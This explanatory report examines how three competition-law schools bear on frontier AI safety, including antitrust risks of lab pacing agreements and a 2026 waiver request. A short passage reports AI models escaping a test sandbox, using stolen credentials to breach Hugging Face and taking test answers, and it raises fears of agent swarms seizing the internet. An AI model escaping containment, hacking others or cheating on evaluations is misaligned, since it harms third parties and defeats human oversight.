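# How Competition-Law Philosophies Shape State Regulation of Frontier AI Safety

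## Competition law and the companies that build frontier AI

Competition law is the law against anticompetitive agreements, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. Americans call it antitrust, after the "trusts" through which nineteenth-century industrialists combined rival firms. Most of its rules are short and general, and courts and officials have applied them to railways, telephones and software. They now have to apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This is awkward because several of the people who run frontier AI companies believe that their own product may be dangerous, and that making it safe could require rivals to act together in ways that competition law normally forbids.

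### The companies and their computing power

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, build frontier AI. Most are now large commercial businesses or parts of one. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All of them need computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips in data centres, to train models and run them for customers. Google has its own data centres and designs some of its own chips, while OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for cloud capacity and investment, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

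A few firms also dominate the cloud and chip markets on which the labs depend. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, starts from the concentration in both these markets and AI models. Further down the supply chain, there are even fewer suppliers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites descriptions of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a near monopolist in advanced chips and of the Dutch company ASML as a nearly total one in the lithography machines that print them. Control of most AI chips, cloud capacity or data centres by a few firms is usually called compute concentration.

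### What competition law covers

Competition law has separate rules for agreements, market power and mergers. The rules on agreements apply to firms that ought to compete but arrange not to. The rules on market power forbid a single firm strong enough to ignore its rivals and customers from misusing that strength. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Tasks & organisational structure*, a German company may lawfully hold a position of economic power but may not abuse it. Merger control applies earlier, as officials examine a deal and try to predict its effects before they appear.

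| | Agreements | Market power | Mergers | Main public enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sherman Act, section 1 | Sherman Act, section 2 | Clayton Act, section 7 | Justice Department; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| European Union | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | Article 102 of the same treaty | EU Merger Regulation (139/2004) | European Commission, with national authorities |
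| Germany | Competition Act (GWB), sections 1 and 2 | GWB, sections 18 to 20 | GWB, sections 35 and 36 | Bundeskartellamt (Federal Cartel Office) |
| United Kingdom | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II | Enterprise Act 2002 | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |

The American system has the most enforcers. Only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes under the Sherman Act, which according to the FTC carry maximum penalties of ten years in prison for an individual and, ordinarily, $100 million for a corporation. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can also sue. So can anyone harmed by a violation, for three times their damages, and private parties bring most American antitrust cases. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC both promised to leave a safety agreement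 alone, a customer or rival could still sue the labs that joined it.

In the EU, the Commission both investigates and decides competition cases. Companies whose turnover exceeds set thresholds must notify it of a merger and wait for clearance, wherever they are headquartered, so a deal between two American firms can need its approval. According to the European Commission's *Mergers Overview*, the test is whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition". When a deal raises concerns, the Commission usually approves it after the parties promise remedies, such as selling part of the business.

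German law has much the same structure, with some additions for large digital companies, mainly section 19a of the GWB, introduced in 2021. The economics ministry cannot influence the Bundeskartellamt's decisions, but it can override them in merger cases only. The minister may permit a merger that the office has blocked, on grounds of the wider economy or the public interest, a power called "Ministerial Authorisation" in the Bundeskartellamt's translation of the Act.

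The British rules derive from the European ones and still resemble them. According to the *Competition Law Map*, a law firm's summary, authorities typically find dominance where a firm has more than 40 per cent of a market. Unlike in the EU, companies can generally choose whether to notify a merger. The CMA can also open a review on its own initiative, and it assesses whether a deal brings a "substantial lessening of competition".

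### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers every agreement "in restraint of trade", a phrase that, read literally, would outlaw almost any business contract. The Supreme Court long ago limited the section to unreasonable restraints, and American judges have two main ways of identifying them.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects. If the only two plumbers in a town agree on a minimum call-out fee, the agreement itself is illegal, and a judge will not hear evidence that the fee was modest or paid for better training. The FTC lists price fixing, bid rigging and market division as the clear cases. Felstead adds agreements to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat the same way.

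Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements, courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. When real estate brokers pool their listings, for example, a buyer can see most of the homes for sale in one place, which no single broker could offer. But the FTC has challenged listing services whose rules excluded brokers who offered a cheap, limited service from the popular home-sale websites. Pooling the listings was useful, and the dispute was over whether it required the exclusion.

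Courts sometimes refuse to apply the per se rule to an agreement that appears to fall under it. According to Felstead, the Supreme Court recognised two grounds for doing so in a 1984 case on college football. Judges may have too little experience with the type of arrangement, or the industry may need some restraints to have a product at all. A sports league cannot exist without agreed rules, so the Court applied the rule of reason to the league's limits on televised games, but still struck them down.

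Under the rule of reason, courts also count only benefits to competition. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. This precedent is a serious obstacle for a lab that hopes to defend an agreement by arguing that it might avert a catastrophe.

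Article 101 works differently. Its first paragraph, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have as their object or effect the restriction of competition. A price cartel is the plainest example. No signed contract is necessary, and even a "gentleman's agreement" can qualify, as Oxford University Press' *EU competition law* notes. The second paragraph makes prohibited agreements void. The third then allows an exception, on four conditions:

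- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that end;
- it leaves the parties no possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The EU exception suits agreements such as one between two manufacturers with complementary skills who develop a better battery together but still compete to sell it. The Commission's 2023 regulation on joint research is based on the expectation that such work will bring consumers newer products, earlier launches or lower prices. In principle, the parties to any agreement can plead the exception, even members of a price cartel, though they hardly ever succeed. An American court that applies the per se rule does not consider justifications at all. German and British law follow the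 European structure of a prohibition followed by an exception.

### Why labs say they cannot slow down alone

If a lab stops work for three months to deal with a dangerous capability in its newest model, customers can move to a rival's model, and investors and researchers may follow. The dangerous capability still emerges once the rival's work reaches the same point. All the labs might prefer everyone to stop, but each does worse by being the only one to stop. Felstead, borrowing from earlier work by Amanda Askell and others, calls this a collective action problem and fears that it will turn into a "race to the bottom" on safety.

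Distrust between labs makes the problem worse, because a promise to slow down is worth little to the other labs if none of them can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists questions that people affected by AI had no good way to answer. One was a developer's question about whether its competitors would follow best practices or "cut corners to gain an advantage".

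The argument became a practical proposal in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive took it up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access like an employee's. But limits on the rate of progress needed coordination across the industry, some of it "legally challenging", and therefore government support.

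At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. A lab can therefore slow down alone to some extent, so the claim that labs cannot is best read as a claim about how much one lab's delay achieves and how long the company can sustain it. Read that way, the claim is plausible, but the companies making it have a commercial interest in what their rivals do next.

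### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Cartels commonly raise prices by agreeing to restrict supply. In a pacing agreement, labs agree to slow or pause the development or release of more capable models. Subscribers then pay the same monthly fee for an older model than they would otherwise have had, which an economist would count as a loss of quality at an unchanged price. In European law, Article 101 comes close to describing this case, since it prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment".

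The legal risk of a pause depends on its form. Felstead analyzes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. If each lab pauses independently, in response only to public pressure, there is little antitrust risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. If the labs sign a contract to pause, they risk being condemned under the per se rule for restricting output. Felstead sees a possible argument for the rule of reason if each lab separately hires the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports that its own model or another lab's has failed. If a statute orders all the labs to pause, they break no antitrust law by complying.

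The difference between pausing independently and pausing together is clear in theory but harder to establish in practice. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Eight days later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a complaint based on the companies' public statements. American courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy, so the plaintiffs have to show that the labs agreed.

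### Three questions

The same three questions arise wherever governments apply competition law, or new rules in the same spirit, to frontier AI. Ordoliberals, the Chicago school and neo-Brandeisians disagree about these questions, as they do about the purpose of competition law.

One question is who should control the chips and data centres used to build frontier AI, and what the state may do when a few companies control most of them. Merger control applies only to deals, and the rules on dominance require an abuse, so a company that grew large by making the best chip may have done nothing unlawful. This gap has led to interest in ex ante regulation, which imposes duties before anyone has proved harm. Safety complicates the matter because having only a few large suppliers makes it easier for the state to monitor AI development, but also gives those suppliers power over every lab that buys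 from them.

Another question is whether rival labs may coordinate on safety, meaning any joint action to reduce AI risk, from sharing test results to slowing development together. Brookings proposed that the authorities should encourage such work as long as it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. Shared testing can meet that condition, but a pacing agreement cannot, because its purpose is to affect output. Labs that want such an agreement have therefore sought an antitrust waiver, a government promise or law that shields a stated kind of cooperation from liability. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for a waiver a ruse. Much of the dispute is about whether companies or a public authority should set the pace, and even people who agree that the pace is too fast disagree about this.

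The number of developers also affects safety. When there are only a few labs, agreement is easier to reach and inspection is easier, but each lab has more power and each failure matters more. With more labs, no single company is indispensable, but more companies are racing each other. Governments influence the number, intentionally or not, when they approve or block mergers, set rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and decide who may release a model. The market may be pushing towards few developers anyway. RAND, a research organisation whose work Felstead cites, found that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, has some features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several.

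## Ordoliberal, Chicago and neo-Brandeisian views of competition law

Competition statutes contain little about their purpose, so the people who apply them have had to decide what it is. German ordoliberals want the state to set general rules that limit private economic power. Members of the Chicago school judge business conduct by its effect on consumers, and fear mistaken intervention more than temporary market power. Neo-Brandeisians, a recent American movement, regard concentrated private power as harmful in itself, to democracy as well as to consumers. The main texts of all three are older than today's frontier AI and mostly concern coal, steel, railways and online shops.

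### Ordoliberals and the rules of the market

Ordoliberalism began in the 1930s at the University of Freiburg, where the economist Walter Eucken worked with two lawyers, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth. Cartels were then common in Germany. *Taming Giants* (Küsters and Oakes, 2021) reports 4 cartel agreements in 1865, about 600 on the eve of the First World War and 2,100 in 1930, an increase partly due to support from the country's highest court. The Nazi government forced through another 1,600 between 1933 and 1936 and had little trouble taking over the existing ones. The ordoliberals concluded that concentrated economic power eventually distorts the political order, which then hands out more economic power.

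Eucken (2006), in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, the English translation of a 1949 essay, blamed laissez-faire for the growth of monopoly. Nineteenth-century states wrote detailed laws on property, contracts and companies, but they left businesses free to choose the form of the market, and businesses often chose monopoly. He observed that three bakers in a medieval town had no reason to compete when they could come to an agreement instead. Private groups then took away the freedom that the state had guaranteed, as employees came to depend on employers and consumers on monopolists.

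His answer was to separate the rules of the market from its results. Businesses decide what to make, which technology to use and where to sell, while the state sets and enforces the rules under which they compete, such as whether they may form cartels. Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, explains that the founders called this framework an economic constitution, and illustrates the idea with examples from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist whom Eucken knew. Banning a poisonous substance from manufacturing, or requiring special precautions in its use, leaves competition intact as long as the restriction binds all producers equally, whereas fixing the price of a particular product interferes with competition. Officials still have to judge case by case whether a ban is worth its cost.

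Eucken's standard was "complete competition", in which each seller, like a wheat farmer, is too small to affect the market price and takes it as given. He gave officials practical signs that a market falls short of this. Loyalty rebates and predatory pricing suggest that somebody has market power, because a firm without it would gain nothing from them. A silk manufacturer that keeps its prices up after the price of raw silk has collapsed is probably a partial monopolist. He also distinguished competition on performance, which he compared to a race run in parallel, from "impediment competition", in which a company cuts off a rival's supplies or ties customers to itself. He wanted the law to forbid impediment outright, along with cartels.

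Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office, bound only by law and separate from the economics ministry, to deal with monopolies that survived these prohibitions. The office would dissolve avoidable monopolies and supervise unavoidable ones, such as a city's gas supplier or a factory whose cost advantages let it serve the whole market. A supervised company would have to behave "as if" it faced complete competition, supplying every customer at the same price, equal to the cost of the last unit produced. The office would revise the price from time to time, so a company that neglected possible improvements could make a loss. For patents, he considered going further and requiring owners to license their inventions for a reasonable fee to anyone seriously interested.

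This programme needs a strong state, but Eucken did not want the state to own or run industry. He argued that nationalisation merges economic with political power and gives the supervisors a stake in the industries they oversee. He was just as doubtful about industries that govern themselves. John Maynard Keynes had proposed in 1926 that semi-autonomous bodies should run parts of the economy for the public good, and Eucken replied that such bodies end up serving their own members. His example was a German law of 1919 that put workers' representatives into the management of the coal syndicate to represent the public. The workers often agreed to higher coal prices when the mines promised them higher wages.

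The plan for supervised monopolies is the weakest part of this scheme. Setting a company's prices comes close to steering results, which ordoliberals otherwise reject, and Eucken admitted that managers give imprecise information about their costs. His pricing rule would also suit frontier AI poorly. Answering one more question costs a lab very little compared with training the model, so a lab that had to charge its marginal cost could not recover its training costs. German economists dropped "as if" regulation during the 1950s.

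### The Chicago school and the cost of mistakes

The Chicago school took shape after 1946, when the University of Chicago's law school hired the economist Aaron Director to lead a research project on free markets. Director also taught a weekly session of the antitrust course, using price theory to analyze the cases. He published little, but *Law and the Future* (Director and Levi, 1956) set out most of what his students later developed. It argued that American law had become preoccupied with the size of companies when it should have examined their conduct, and that much of the conduct courts condemned was unlikely to exclude rivals and might even increase output. Keith Hylton's *A Note on Director & Levi (1956)* suggested that the article's title should have included the word "manifesto".

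Robert Bork, who had worked with Director, developed these ideas into a complete theory in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He held that the only proper goal of antitrust is consumer welfare, by which he meant efficiency, both in producing goods at the lowest cost and in directing resources to the goods people value most. The paradox in his title is that a law meant to promote competition had raised prices for consumers by protecting inefficient competitors. A large market share might only show that a company had a better product or lower costs. In practice, the consumer welfare standard became a test of whether conduct harms consumers through price, output, quality or innovation.

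Chicago reasoning assumes that companies maximise profit. If a practice gives customers a worse deal, rivals can profit by offering a better one, so a practice that survives in a competitive market probably has some benefit. A manufacturer that forbids shops to discount its products, for example, may want them to compete by giving better advice. The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning. In 1977 and 2007 it moved restrictions that manufacturers place on their dealers from the per se rule to the rule of reason. In 1993 it ruled that a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must show that the defendant could later recoup its losses.

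In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago professor and later a judge, proposed that the legal system should minimise the sum of three costs: harmful practices that escape condemnation, competitive practices that courts condemn or deter, and the expense of the system itself (quoted in Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*). He thought judges in doubt should acquit, because mistaken bans last longer than mistaken acquittals. A precedent that bans a useful practice, he argued, stops every other company from using it, whereas the high prices that result from allowing a harmful one attract new competitors, who erode the monopoly. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, write that the Supreme Court has embedded this proposition deeply in antitrust law, and they defend it for digital markets.

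Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts error-cost analysis but disputes the factual assumptions that Chicago lawyers bring to it. He argues that they have no good grounds to assume that mistaken precedents outlast market power, that complaining competitors manipulate the antitrust agencies, or that courts cannot tell exclusion from competition. Without those assumptions, the same analysis no longer favours defendants.

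Much therefore depends on how fast new competitors arrive, which in frontier AI varies along the supply chain. A new chatbot can reach the market in months, but nobody has yet matched ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Easterbrook also counted only economic losses. If leniency towards one company leads to an accident with a dangerous model, new competitors cannot undo the accident. This does not refute his argument about competition, but the argument does not automatically apply to safety.

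The Chicago school favours narrow enforcement of competition law. According to Baker, Bork wanted the law to attack only three classes of behaviour, the first being "naked" agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. Easterbrook doubted that judges could design a successful break-up. Milton Friedman, the school's best-known economist, thought that most industries were competitive and that governments were usually to blame for the exceptions.

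### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, also at Chicago, stated Friedman's suspicion most fully in his article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that industries want regulation and politicians supply it in return for votes and money. Established companies want the state to keep newcomers out, and they usually win because each has a great deal at stake while each consumer loses only a little. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. When established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, economists call it regulatory capture.

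Eucken had described something similar two decades earlier. He wrote that once pressure groups exist, they gain influence over legislation, obtain measures that consolidate their position, and then gain still more. He was especially wary of licences that depend on proof of need, and of bans on investment. Even if several companies remain in a market closed this way, they can form a cartel much more easily because no outsider can undercut them. Küsters and Oakes connect this to lobbying by technology companies today, which they compare with the pressure of special interests on the weak Weimar state.

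Readers of the Chicago economist George Stigler generally wanted less regulation, while the ordoliberal Walter Eucken wanted general rules with few exceptions and an enforcer that ministers and lobbyists could not influence.

Regulatory capture is not inevitable. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most of the large carriers opposed it. Capture is hard to prove from a company's behaviour alone, because a lab that wants to burden smaller rivals and a lab that fears the technology may both ask for safety legislation. The rules themselves are better evidence. Capture is more likely when a rule costs newcomers more than it costs its sponsors, and less likely when it requires the sponsors to do something expensive that they would not otherwise do.

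### Neo-Brandeisians and private power

Louis Brandeis was a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916. Manuel Wörsdörfer, writing for ProMarket, describes him as the architect of the platform on which Woodrow Wilson created the FTC and introduced the Clayton Act. Brandeis warned of a "curse of bigness". He thought the great trusts threatened political as well as economic liberty, and he attacked the bankers who sat on the boards of companies that should have been competing. He also distrusted big government, and wanted what he called regulated competition, in which the law prevents monopolies instead of managing them after they arise.

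His modern followers date their movement from Lina Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a law student and titled in answer to Bork. Amazon had kept its prices low for years and given up profits in order to grow, so its conduct raised few concerns under a test focused on consumer prices. Khan argued that the test didn't account for how power builds up. Investors rewarded growth over profit, which made selling below cost rational, and Amazon's rivals had come to depend on its marketplace and deliveries, which let it learn from their sales and compete against them. She proposed either preventing platforms from becoming dominant, through stricter rules on low pricing and on expansion into neighbouring businesses, or accepting their dominance and imposing the duties that railways and utilities have long had, chiefly to serve everyone on equal terms. President Biden made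 Khan chair of the FTC in 2021.

Neo-Brandeisians judge wrongdoing by market structure. In *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*, Auer and Radic, who are critics of the movement, list three claims it rejects: that a company's size has nothing to do with its power, that mergers generally benefit consumers, and that wrongful convictions cost more than wrongful acquittals. They quote Khan's remark that "the word efficiency doesn't appear anywhere in the antitrust statutes". Neo-Brandeisians prefer clear presumptions, for example against mergers in concentrated markets, because a detailed study of effects favours the side that can afford more economists. Auer and Radic reply that this approach protects small companies at the expense of customers who want better and cheaper goods, and that it lacks new economic findings like those that supported the Chicago school. They add that the consumer welfare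 standard still guides American antitrust law.

In *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020), the law professor Sanjukta Paul made the neo-Brandeisian argument that matters most for cooperation between labs. Paul argued that every economy is full of coordination, so antitrust decides who may coordinate rather than choosing between competition and coordination. A trucking company may set one price for the work of a thousand drivers it employs, but if those drivers owned their trucks and agreed on a price, they would be a cartel. The law permits coordination through ownership and control and forbids it among independent equals, and Paul thinks this preference favours the powerful without any good economic reason.

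The movement is therefore less hostile to agreements than its reputation suggests, at least when the parties are small. Brandeis dissented in 1921 when the Supreme Court condemned several hundred hardwood producers for exchanging detailed information on prices and stocks. He saw this as an attempt by small businesses to compete intelligently, and warned that they might merge if the law prevented it. Some neo-Brandeisians put more weight on public rules than on private cooperation. The movement has also not agreed on which firms are small enough to deserve this tolerance.

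### How well the labels hold

Stones (2024), in *Antitrust Schools of Thought*, argues that the usual textbook contrast between ordoliberals as opponents of big business and Chicago as its defender comes largely from comparing Freiburg in the 1930s and 1940s with Chicago from the 1950s onwards. In 1934 Henry Simons, who taught economics at Chicago's law school before Director, wanted the "outright dismantling of our gigantic corporations" and believed that few firms needed more than 5 per cent of their market. In 1947 Director raised the idea of a direct limit on corporate size, and Eucken was the first to speak in his support, but Director had changed his mind by about 1950.

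Ordoliberals changed their views over the same years. Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's economics minister, and his official Alfred Müller-Armack came to value the efficiency of large companies. Böhm had demanded "pitiless de-concentration" in 1947, but in the committee that drafted the German Competition Act of 1957 he argued for controlling abuses instead. Cole and Hartmann, in *Ordoliberalism*, reconstructed the committee's debates from its archives and concluded that the usual account of the school is partly wrong. The German negotiators of the Treaty of Rome also argued for controlling abuses, while the French preferred to prohibit dominance itself. This is partly why European law forbids only the abuse of dominance.

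Stones's work gives reason not to assume that an ordoliberal would break up a company merely because it is large. Still, the German reformers gave a public authority the continuing task of monitoring dominant firms, while the Chicago scholars Bork and Easterbrook regarded most cases about a single firm's conduct as likely mistakes.

Wörsdörfer also challenges the labels, by comparing Brandeis with Eucken. Both men valued competition as a means to a free society, feared the political influence of large companies and accepted break-ups in specific circumstances. Both wanted to separate commercial from investment banking. He suggests that a policy based on their common ground would act before harm occurs and require merging companies to prove that their deal serves the public interest. The resemblance is real, but it depends on Eucken's early work, before his colleagues softened their views.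 The two also differed on private agreements, since Eucken wanted to ban cartels without exempting small firms.

Massarotto (2026), in *Regulating Tech Titans*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because she compares legal traditions rather than two thinkers. She traces the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 to ordoliberalism, with its strong state and formal rules. The act imposes duties and prohibitions on very large platforms, called "gatekeepers", without requiring the Commission to define a market or prove harm to consumers. The Commission has designated Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Google, Meta and Microsoft. American antitrust grew out of judge-made law and neoclassical economics, and Massarotto thinks that copying the European act, as several bills in Congress have tried to do since 2021, would force "a square peg into a round hole". The two conclusions can both be true, because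 even if Brandeis's ideas resembled Eucken's, an American agency with neo-Brandeisian aims still has to win its cases before courts that judge harm by Chicago standards.

Some American conservatives fit none of the three schools. Before he became vice-president, J.D. Vance praised Khan's work at the FTC, and as Massarotto notes, the Trump administration made control of the big technology companies a priority. National conservatives argue that large companies can threaten liberty as governments do, above all by deciding what people may say online, and that antitrust should protect workers and communities as well as consumers. This departs from the Chicago school, but it is not neo-Brandeisian either, because national conservatives are generally hostile to new regulation and the agencies that would write it, and many of them welcome a very large American company when its main rival is Chinese.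 Ordoliberals would object that a government that favours or punishes particular companies is steering market outcomes. An enforcement decision by this administration may therefore resemble neo-Brandeisian or Chicago policy without being based on either.

### What each school implies for frontier AI

None of the founding texts discusses AI, so the entries below are inferences from them, to be tested against what governments and courts have done.

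| Expectations to test | Ordoliberal | Chicago | Neo-Brandeisian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should control compute? | Private owners, under an independent authority that keeps markets open and makes indispensable suppliers treat all labs equally | Whoever wins it in the market; no action without proof of harm to consumers | Many owners; separate compute from model development, or regulate it like a utility |
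| May rival labs coordinate on safety? | Not on pace or output; the state may set one rule for all | Joint testing, if it does not restrict output; a pacing agreement is a cartel | Not the dominant labs; perhaps smaller firms or workers; public bodies should set the pace |
| Few developers or many? | Many, or a few under supervision; safety rules must not close the market | Whatever number competition produces; suspicion of rules that raise the cost of entry | Many, even at some cost in efficiency |

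An official who follows Eucken would first find out why a compute supplier is powerful. If its position comes from exclusive contracts, patents or acquisitions, the official would remove that obstacle to competition. If it comes from real cost advantages, as with a chip factory so expensive that the market supports only one, the company could keep its position but would have to sell to every lab on the same terms. A post-war ordoliberal would act only after an abuse. A Chicago lawyer would ask whether chips are scarcer or more expensive than they would otherwise be, and would expect high profits to bring in competitors, as when Google designed its own chips. A neo-Brandeisian would worry that labs depend on cloud companies that supply and finance them while also building their own models, a position that resembles the one Khan described at Amazon.

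All three schools would condemn a private agreement among the largest labs to slow development, but they differ on why and on what should be done instead. Bork, of the Chicago school, would see the agreement as a naked restriction of output, and an antitrust waiver for it as the state licensing a cartel. Chicago economics also predicts that such a pact would last only if its members could detect cheating. Opening training runs to outside inspectors would make cheating easier to detect, which would help sustain a safety pause but also an ordinary cartel.

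Ordoliberals also object to private groups making law. Böhm complained that associations replaced the civil code with their own terms of business and enforced them through arbitration that resembled private criminal justice. A committee of labs that decided when a model was too dangerous to train, and punished members that disobeyed, would be open to the same objection. A statute that imposed the same precautions on every developer would avoid it, because the statute would work like a ban on a poisonous substance. Ordoliberals would not want competition authorities to set these precautions, however. Wörsdörfer (2022), in *What Happened to ‘Big Tech’ and Antitrust?*, warns that using antitrust for every kind of regulatory concern would overburden it and invite more lobbying.

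Neo-Brandeisians divide over safety coordination. Those who accept Paul's argument cannot reject it simply because it is coordination, and must ask who is coordinating and with what power. That test would count against a pact between companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but might favour one between university laboratories and small developers, or a joint refusal by engineers at several labs to work on a dangerous system. Those who put democratic control first would distrust even the smaller organisations' pact if it decided a question that affects everyone.

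The number of developers is the hardest question for all three schools, because their reasons for wanting competition have nothing to do with accidents. Eucken preferred many firms, but he also thought that a handful would behave almost competitively under a watchful supervisory office. He gave the example of seven cement producers after the end of their cartel. That comes close to a case for a few closely supervised labs. He would object to a licence that fixed their number, and a cap on training runs might count as one of the investment bans he opposed, even if its purpose was safety. The Chicago school has no preferred number. Its members would rely on liability law or narrow regulation to deal with danger to bystanders, and would look closely at who had asked for the regulation.

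Neo-Brandeisians have their own safety argument for spreading AI development across many firms. According to Wörsdörfer, Brandeis and Eucken both worried about banks that become too big to fail. Similarly, a government that depends on one or two labs may hesitate to shut down a faulty model. The opposing concern is that competing labs will race each other. A neo-Brandeisian can answer that public rules should remove the advantage of hurrying, but the case for many developers then depends on whether a government can enforce safety rules on all of them.

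## The 2026 request for a US antitrust waiver to slow AI development

Labs publicly discussed a joint slowdown some months before any of them asked for a waiver. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI had not reached that point, and that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

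Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied at the end of that month that the offer had a central legal problem. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months, but no lab stopped because none could be confident that the others would. For a pause to hold, labs therefore need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, verification and some consequence for cheating. In court, those same features would help a plaintiff prove the agreement and its terms. Felstead thought Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a pause, but did not want labs to have a general antitrust exemption.

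### From a staff statement to a waiver

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wrote that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown and not a pause.

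The statement followed an accident during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took the answers to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a notable change for an executive whom Axios described as a leading proponent of acceleration.

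Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the statement's general wish into a plan. His two reasons for it were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in the incident, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan began with evaluators inside each lab. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and the last step was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

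The waiver belonged to this middle step. As Stan reported, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need one. Labs can often write common safety standards without a waiver, but agreeing on how fast to develop AI would be legally risky. They were already cooperating to some degree. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quoted OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that OpenAI had been engaging with the other two companies for several weeks.

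Amodei's request also left open what form the help should take. The form matters because a promise by the federal agencies not to sue would leave the labs exposed to private and state lawsuits. Only Congress, or the president under a law Congress has already passed, can rule out those suits. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

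### The other labs reply

Altman responded the day the essay was published. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to the blogger Rod Trent. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Trent treated this speed as a reason for suspicion and wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

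Three days later Altman went further and said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, also reported that he distinguished pacing from stopping. A lab that decides on its own to slow down makes no agreement and needs no permission, whatever its rivals do. Altman's remark therefore supports a narrower reading than that of commentators who took it to mean he thought a waiver unnecessary. It leaves open whether the labs could lawfully promise each other to slow down, which was the case Amodei had raised.

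Amodei said publicly that coordination on the pace of development needed legal protection, and Altman then said his company would go ahead without it. The consumers who sued the labs that month quote both remarks in their complaint.

### Washington's answer

President Trump first responded that AI needed no regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called that view foolish but also opposed the labs' plan, warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

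David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had set out the most detailed objection in August, before the waiver was proposed. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models waiting for approval would "create long queues" and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints.

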